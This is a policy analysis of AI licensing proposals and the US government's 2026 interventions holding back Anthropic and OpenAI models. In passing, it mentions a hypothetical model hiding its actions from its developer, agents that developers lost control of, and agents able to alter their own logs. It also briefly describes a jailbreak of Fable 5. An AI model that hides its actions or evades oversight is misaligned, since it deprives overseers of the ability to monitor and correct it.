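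Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. That would be approval regulation, with an industry-funded body granting approval instead of the government. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. That schedule was ambitious, since the body would need to hire experts, raise money and agree on tests.

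Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator under the SEC. The report said it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The administration also circulated a draft executive order for such a body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

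The choice of the SEC is odd. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has set up self-regulatory organizations for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, so Fortune's (2026) report that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organizations seems too strong. Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervising agency out of CAISI instead.

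Thomas also fills in much of what Hassabis left open. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, close to FINRA's current split of 12 to 10. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule and could write its own if the industry body failed to act. Models would need to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them. A developer that lost a dispute could appeal to the board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the existing proposals, since they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that disobeyed. Until they do, the body would be closer to a testing service than to a licensing authority.

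Anthropic has supported both strong and weak versions of government control. In July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But in October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that outside evaluators would not need a license.

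Amodei went further again in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This is the clearest example so far of a checkpoint before internal use. It responds to the worry about recursive self-improvement without requiring a test that nobody has, because a waiting period requires only a set number of days and a definition of "much stronger".

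### Permission, or the power to stop

These proposals differ mainly when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A licensing law keeps the model off the market until the developer resolves the doubt, while a law that only lets the government stop a model leaves it on the market until officials can show that it is dangerous.

The history of American drug regulation shows there are positions in between. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a toxic ingredient killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had tested it only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress gave officials more time and required them to approve a drug before it could be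 sold. Like the 1938 law, OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer proceed when the deadline passes, but it is weaker because CAISI couldn't stop a release even if it finished on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

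A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. If a final order followed a provisional one, a model could be suspended for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would rule out the kind of export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

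*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is effectively an approval regulator, because companies won't release something they expect to lose. This is true only if the power is easy to use. Suppose testers catch a new model hiding its actions from its developer but can't tell whether it could do serious harm. A licensing authority would refuse permission because of that uncertainty. The Commerce Secretary would struggle to call the risk both catastrophic and imminent, so the company could release the model. But the Secretary's power would extend to training and internal use, which many of the licensing proposals don't cover.

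The licenses the bill would create are for inspectors. Each company in the highest tier would have to hire an independent verification organization that holds a federal license. This organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would have no power to stop the model. Companies would choose and pay their inspectors, which would give inspectors a reason to be lenient. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on how independent the inspectors are.

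The inspectors would judge whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a very useful model could justify considerable danger, even though the people in danger might not be the ones who benefit. The bill's summary also says that companies must undergo this assessment, but not that they must pass it. If they don't have to pass, the FRONTIER Act doesn't fully answer ARI's complaint that no law or current proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

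In the table, the party with the burden of proof is the one that loses if the evidence is unclear.

| Proposal | Who decides | At what stage | On what standard | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | The government | Before release or sharing | Guarantees of security | Developer |
| Altman, May 2023 | A new agency | Development and release | Safety standards, including risk assessments | Developer |
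| Microsoft, May 2023 | A new agency | Before release, with a separate license for data centers | Safety and security requirements | Developer |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | An independent oversight body | Before release | Risk management, testing, data controls and incident reporting | Developer |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | A new federal regulator | Before training, and before release or internal use | Overwhelming confidence that the model meets each requirement | Developer |
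| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Before release | Taking part in the tests, with no pass mark | Nobody has to prove safety |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The developer, after a government evaluation | Before release | None that binds the developer | Nobody has to prove safety |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Before release, voluntary at first | Passing the body's tests | Developer, once the tests are compulsory |
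| Treasury plan, July 2026 | A new regulator under the SEC | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A court | When the government asks it to block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government | Training, and before a much stronger model helps build the next | Risk assessments and outside testing | The government has to act to block training, but the waiting period needs no proof |

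## What happened when the US government held back AI models in 2026?

While Congress debated who should be able to stop an AI model, the Trump administration used its existing powers to hold models back. In June 2026, it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. No law required a license to release any of these models.

### The June order and its disclaimer

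The episode began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

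Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who would get it early to strengthen their defenses. The developer would also help the government choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, although the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

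Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The White House also denied on social media that it was conducting AI model oversight, which it called government overreach. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that the president would have needed an existing or new statute to create a licensing system lawfully. But the disclaimer covers only that section, so it did not limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

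### What the June 12 directive required

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the letter told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, although some accounts say it ordered the models off the market. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes its scope as Anthropic did.

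Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the policy, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic didn't mention a deadline in its statement, but nobody could have checked the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users in 90 minutes.

The Commerce Department first allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Fable 5 returned to the public the same day, while other accounts give July 1.

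### How an export rule became a release permit

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually imposes this requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

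Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company needs a license to serve any foreigner and can't tell which users are foreigners, then in practice it needs that license to release the model at all. It can't safely serve anyone until the department grants the license or withdraws the letter.

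It is doubtful that the law allows this. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it best fitted a model's weights, which never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Harvard Law Review is more skeptical. A user sees only the answer, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although it cited a regulation on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China.

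The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The company Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

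### How dangerous was Fable 5?

The administration says Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. He described the flaw as serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amazon's reported role makes this account more credible, because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to exaggerate a problem with the company's product.

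Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

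Both sides accept that somebody got past the safeguards in some way, but they disagree about how much this would help an attacker. Testers could answer that question by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks and comparing the results. The government has not published such a comparison. The return of the models doesn't settle the dispute either, since officials might have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or because they had concluded that the flaw was minor.

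### OpenAI agrees to wait

On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to do so. On social media, Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI also said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

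The government issued no public order this time. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made government approval a formal part of releasing frontier models.

### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its August 1 deadline for the framework but refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. An unnamed official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

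People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Protect Democracy's summary of their accounts, it covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would review a model for 30 days. During that time, the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use of it. If this is accurate, the framework regulates internal use as well as release.

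A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Test results may also have become harder to get. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

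On September 1, Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

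The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security. That reason seems to conflict with the official's remark in August that the material was unclassified. The executive order calls for classified tests but not for a secret framework. No full text was publicly available by early December, so a company that wasn't invited to the briefings still can't read the rules for reviewing its models.

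### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, made the best-known argument for calling it licensing. He made it in the center's article and again in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security (Conner, 2026). Both articles therefore represent the same analyst's opinion.

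Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but he argues that together they amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

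Others reached the same conclusion before he did. When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it was creating an involuntary preapproval system. Its author saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concluded from the news about OpenAI that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

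The weak point in this argument is its circumstantial evidence of a threat. Nobody has published a message in which officials told OpenAI what would happen if it refused, and the company may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, said the episode raised the question of whether the country should have a licensing regime, and that Congress would have to set the standards and the process. He did not describe the June directive itself as such a regime.

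In June, the government could also refuse permission without the set criteria that a license requires, or at least without any that outsiders could see. The companies needed permission but couldn't know in advance how to qualify for it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

### How it compares with a license set out in law

The table compares the two interventions and the August framework with what a licensing statute would normally provide.

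| | Typical statutory license | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | In the law or regulations | None | None | None; the tests are classified |
| Deadline for a decision | Often fixed in advance | None known; took 18 days | None known; took 12 days | Reportedly 30 days |
| Reasons given | In writing, to the applicant | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic | None published | Not known |
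| Appeal | To a senior official or tribunal, then a court | A lawsuit with uncertain prospects | No order to appeal against | None in the executive order |
| Equal treatment | The same rules for every applicant | An order to one company | A request to one company | Open models excluded; only some companies briefed |

There is a good argument for keeping some of the criteria secret. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn from them. But this doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, who decides, or how a developer can object.

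The lack of reasons also makes an appeal harder, because a company can't show that officials made a mistake if it doesn't know what they found. Export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, and Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The FRONTIER Act would provide a hearing and require the government to prove its case.

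The most disputed point is whether the government treated AI companies equally. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over this in court when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion of a vendetta, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic first and it refused, which would be an innocent explanation for the difference. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

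Conner gives a hypothetical example of how an administration could abuse this discretion. Before an election, it could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee.

### Can the government review models quickly?

The government stopped two models within hours and cleared all the models it had held back within three weeks. Reviewing a model in less than a month therefore seems feasible, at least for two companies that have the attention of senior officials. China's reviews of chatbots, by comparison, often take several months. But outsiders don't know what the American reviewers tested, or whether either company changed its models before officials cleared them, so the speed of the reviews is weak evidence of their quality.

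Fable 5 had already been through one round of government testing. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The jailbreak that alarmed officials still came to light, which is a good argument for letting a regulator withdraw permission after release.

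The directive was also crude. It cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rasser argues that the United States has no standard process for assessing such risks and no proportionate remedies. A licensing authority with more remedies might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running, provided the company blocked the disputed kind of request until it fixed the flaw.

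Nobody knows what hackers would have done with the models, so nobody can say whether the 18 days prevented an attack. The experience of two companies also can't show how officials would cope with dozens of models a year, or with a developer that refused to comply and went to court. Both companies wanted to sell their models widely and had a lot to lose from a long fight with the government.

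## Would licensing reduce risk or mainly protect the leading companies?

Licensing would probably reduce some risk and also give the leading companies some protection. It would force every frontier developer to take precautions that only the careful ones take now, but it would also make entering the field more expensive. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether officials could recognize a dangerous project in time and who would end up writing the rules.

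### The argument for licensing

The argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause some kinds of harm that nobody can repair afterward.
2. Developers don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause.
3. Penalties after the event come too late.
4. A regulator can judge safety well enough in advance.

If all harm were repairable, courts could order compensation afterward. Developers would be careful without a license if they had to pay for all the harm they caused or feared the penalties enough. If officials can't judge safety in advance, a license causes delay without making anyone safer.

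The incidents that leading developers disclosed in 2026 only partly support the claim about irreparable harm. They show that a developer can lose control of its agents for a while, but they don't show that the loss can be permanent. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, for example. The better evidence is that no court can recover every copy of a model's weights once a thief or the developer has spread them. Deaths are irreversible too, though no disclosed incident has come close to a catastrophe.

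The claim that companies don't bear the full cost of the damage they risk is easier to defend. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. The release looks worthwhile to the company if it expects to profit by more than that.

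Competition makes this worse. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Companies do sometimes hold back, and Anthropic recently postponed some releases and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But a competitor that doesn't wait gains six weeks, which is a good reason to want the same rule for everyone.

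Penalties can work before any harm occurs, because people who expect a fine behave differently. But the company in the example has no more to fear from a $1 trillion judgment than from a $100 billion one. Compulsory insurance, which Bengio now supports, would help, since an insurer would want to inspect the company before selling it a policy. Governments can also act before a court does, as the June order to Anthropic showed. Penalties and emergency orders are least useful against harm that happens very fast or that comes from stolen or published model weights.

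### Can officials judge safety in advance?

This premise is the weakest, and critics object that there is no agreed safety standard to apply. Guha and colleagues compare AI tests with crash tests, which work because they imitate common accidents. General-purpose models have no particular task, so nobody can list every situation a test should imitate. Even a single-purpose tool can surprise its testers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of the company Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

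A regulator can be useful without being able to predict exactly what a product will do. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tells the story of thalidomide in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the drug in 1960 and 1961, didn't know that it caused birth defects. She thought the manufacturer's evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Thalidomide caused birth defects in around 10,000 children in other countries, and in very few in the United States.

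An AI official could also refuse an application because the evidence was thin, but Kelsey could tell the company what kind of study she wanted. If nobody knows what evidence would be enough, refusing every doubtful application amounts to a ban on frontier models.

Carpenter himself has doubts about copying drug regulation. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell point out that the "product" is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the worst harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and many parties build and adapt a model. They recommend learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and improving the tests.

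A developer's precautions are much easier to judge than the safety of its model. An inspector can check whether a test network is sealed off from the internet, whether agents can alter their own logs, and who has access to the weights. A competent security inspector could have objected to the disabled safeguards and unprotected logs in OpenAI's July test without knowing how to measure a model's safety. For now, the best case for licensing is that it would check how companies work. Regulators could add judgments about the models as the tests improve.

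### Entry, prices and safety in other licensed industries

Licensing usually reduces the number of new companies entering a market, but its effect on safety varies. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new medicines introduced each year fell from around 40 to 16 after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Drug innovation slowed in Britain too, so the law was only part of the reason. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in *JAMA* in 2020 that the median new medicine cost about $1.1 billion to bring to market, including failed projects. A careful company would pay for some of that research without any law, but few startups could raise that much money alone.

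Medical devices are a closer comparison for a small AI developer. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months (34 percent) longer than those that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. Approval took less time once the regulator had published objective guidelines, which suggests that some of the delay came from uncertainty about the rules.

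In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied what happened when US officials relaxed the rules for certain types of medical device. More firms entered, prices fell, and serious injuries and deaths didn't measurably increase. Rogers suggests that companies paid more attention to safety because deregulation exposed them to more lawsuits. The study is good evidence against keeping strict approval for devices that officials already understand, but weaker evidence about licensing a technology as new as frontier AI.

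Licensing in other occupations has sometimes reduced risk and sometimes mainly protected established practitioners. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century laws requiring American midwives to hold licenses reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's checkup by 3 to 16 percent without reducing infant deaths. The results probably differ because many midwives lacked the training the law made them get, while nurse practitioners were already well trained. A license for AI developers should likewise help most if it requires precautions they don't already take.

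Airlines needed two licenses until 1978, and the difference between them matters for AI. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline, while the Federal Aviation Administration checked whether an airline was safe. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that the board had received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines since 1950 and had granted none. Congress then phased out the board's control over entry and kept the safety license. The median fare fell by almost 40 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2006, according to the Government Accountability Office. Flying also became safer. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident killed more than one person on a US airline's passenger jet.

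The safety license did not keep new airlines out the way the board's economic license had. An AI law could apply this lesson by barring officials from considering whether the market needs another developer.

### How closely does AI resemble drugs, aircraft or reactors?

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | A fixed substance for stated uses | A design | A plant at a particular site | A model that can gain abilities from new tools or further training |
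| Evidence of safety | Trials on patients | Test flights and decades of accident reports | Engineering analysis and a few serious accidents | Test scores, which may not carry over to real use |
| Main danger before approval | To people in the trials | To test crews | Low before the fuel arrives | Theft, misuse or loss of control during training and testing |
| Can officials withdraw it? | Mostly, through a recall | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Yes, though the waste remains | Only if nobody else has a copy |

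AI resembles nuclear reactors in that the people at risk often have no dealings with the company. Licensed industries can also stall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorized no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although weak demand and high costs also contributed. The greatest difference is that AI models are easier to copy than reactors. A thief can download a model, and a small company can adapt one for a few thousand dollars.

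Medicine licensing is the least suitable model for AI licensing, though supporters often cite it, because developers constantly update AI models. If each update needed a new license, a company might delay fixing a security flaw. US officials have begun to address this problem for medical AI by approving a plan for certain future changes along with the original product. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach would transfer easily to general-purpose models, since it relies on a limited set of uses.

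### Would the leading companies write the rules?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published his plan for federal legislation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. Sacks argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The same charge would apply even more strongly to a full licensing system, which the plan does not create.

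Sacks is right about fixed costs, which weigh more on smaller companies. If the rules cost $20 million a year to follow, they would take up 0.2% of the AI budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but people disagree about how high it should be. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the leading models.

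How a law counts computing also affects who needs a license. Suppose a business slightly adapts an open-weight model that took 10^26 operations to train. If the law counts the original training, as New York's does, the adapted model is above the threshold even though the business did almost none of the computing. A licensing law could avoid covering such a business by adding a revenue test like New York's, or by exempting small modifications that don't add dangerous abilities.

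Other critics want regulation but don't want Amodei to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is harmful, but objects that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants rules, but not ones written by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both arguments are about who should write the rules, so a legislature could accept them and still require licenses.

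Companies can also capture a regulator by making the rules too weak. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised revisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Such a bill would do little to keep small competitors out, but it would protect Anthropic's own releases.

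Carpenter warned in a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, against concluding that companies have captured a regulator just because its decisions favor them. An honest regulator may approve an established company's product sooner because it knows the company well. This still puts newcomers at a disadvantage, but published criteria and help with applications would address it. Capture calls for independent board members and limits on moving between jobs at the regulator and in the industry.

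The companies' sincerity is hard to test. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on the intelligence of AI systems, under which companies would prove their safeguards before going further. Such limits could restrict the leaders more than anyone, or protect their lead by stopping others from overtaking them. Sacks may also be biased, since he is a venture capitalist and his industry funds startups. He told CBS News in September that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Leaving safety to developers avoids regulatory capture, but it doesn't address the gap between the losses developers would bear and those everyone else would.

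### Would officials be competent and quick enough?

Officials would have to write criteria, review applications and catch violations, and the people who can do this work earn far more at AI companies than in government. Stanford HAI adds that a single AI regulator could conflict with agencies that already oversee particular uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but it had nearly three decades to learn how after approving the first in 1995.

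More money would help a licensing agency review applications faster. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and by 2018 a standard review took about 10 months. Some researchers think that officials also saved time by accepting weaker evidence. A regulator that depends on the industry's fees has a reason to please the companies it regulates, so a legislature should set the fees in advance and not let companies negotiate them.

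The harm from delaying a model is easy to overlook, which gives licensing officials a reason to be too cautious. If an official licenses a model that helps someone attack a hospital, everybody will know whom to blame, but probably nobody will find out if the official holds back a model that would have found a flaw in the hospital's software.

VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades, a discovery the company disclosed in November. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. A license required only for release wouldn't have delayed this discovery, but one required for internal use might have. The best answer is a narrow license that quickly allows defensive research in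 a secure environment, before officials decide about wider use.

Models also change faster than laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) complains mainly that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. A licensing statute should therefore leave the details of the tests to rules that officials can revise, although this also gives officials more discretion, which they could abuse.

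### Would licensing concentrate power?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing could concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, he argues, so a regulator that wanted such a guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. The company's staff would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, so would they, and others would try to steal the model or get jobs that gave them access to it. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build the technology.

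Howard would regulate the use of AI, for example in medicine, but not its development. He argues that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. This distinction was fairly natural in 2023, but the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, has made it less clear. A law on use that also covered such tests would regulate much of what developers do before release.

Howard's worry about power is harder to answer. Training costs already limit frontier AI development to a handful of companies, so his scenario doesn't depend on licensing, but a license could make the concentration permanent. A license could also reduce the danger if it covered those companies' internal use of their models and required outside evaluators in their offices. The unpublished review rules of 2026 showed that governments need limits too.

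The usual alternative to licensing is to make developers liable for harm, but Howard opposes this as well. He argues, in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could then afford to create general-purpose models. If he is right, liability would also create barriers to entry.

### Open-weight models and independent research

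Open-weight developers have the most to lose from licensing. They can't recall a model once they have released its weights, so a cautious official would demand more evidence from them than from a company that can switch its model off. Howard argues that open release lets far more people find flaws and build defenses. Researchers outside the companies also need the weights for some of their work, such as studying a model's internal activity or retraining it to see which safeguards fail.

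Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that if thousands of apps rely on one company's model, a single security flaw can affect them all. They also warn that a job applicant could be rejected everywhere if all employers used the same model to screen résumés. Licensing would make both problems worse if it reduced the number of models to choose from.

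A license required only for the largest training runs would leave most open-weight models and academic projects alone, and officials could require licensed companies to give independent researchers secure access. But Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing is especially inadequate if it covers only models above a certain scale. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and adapt. No threshold can spare every small developer and still cover every dangerous model, so controls on laboratory materials and faster repair of software flaws would have to address the risks from models below it.

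### Developers beyond the license's reach

In a 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law and would become harder to catch as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train, because renting the 384 chips it needed for 60 days would cost about $800,000 at the lowest price they found. They concluded that licensing would delay such developers by a few years at most.

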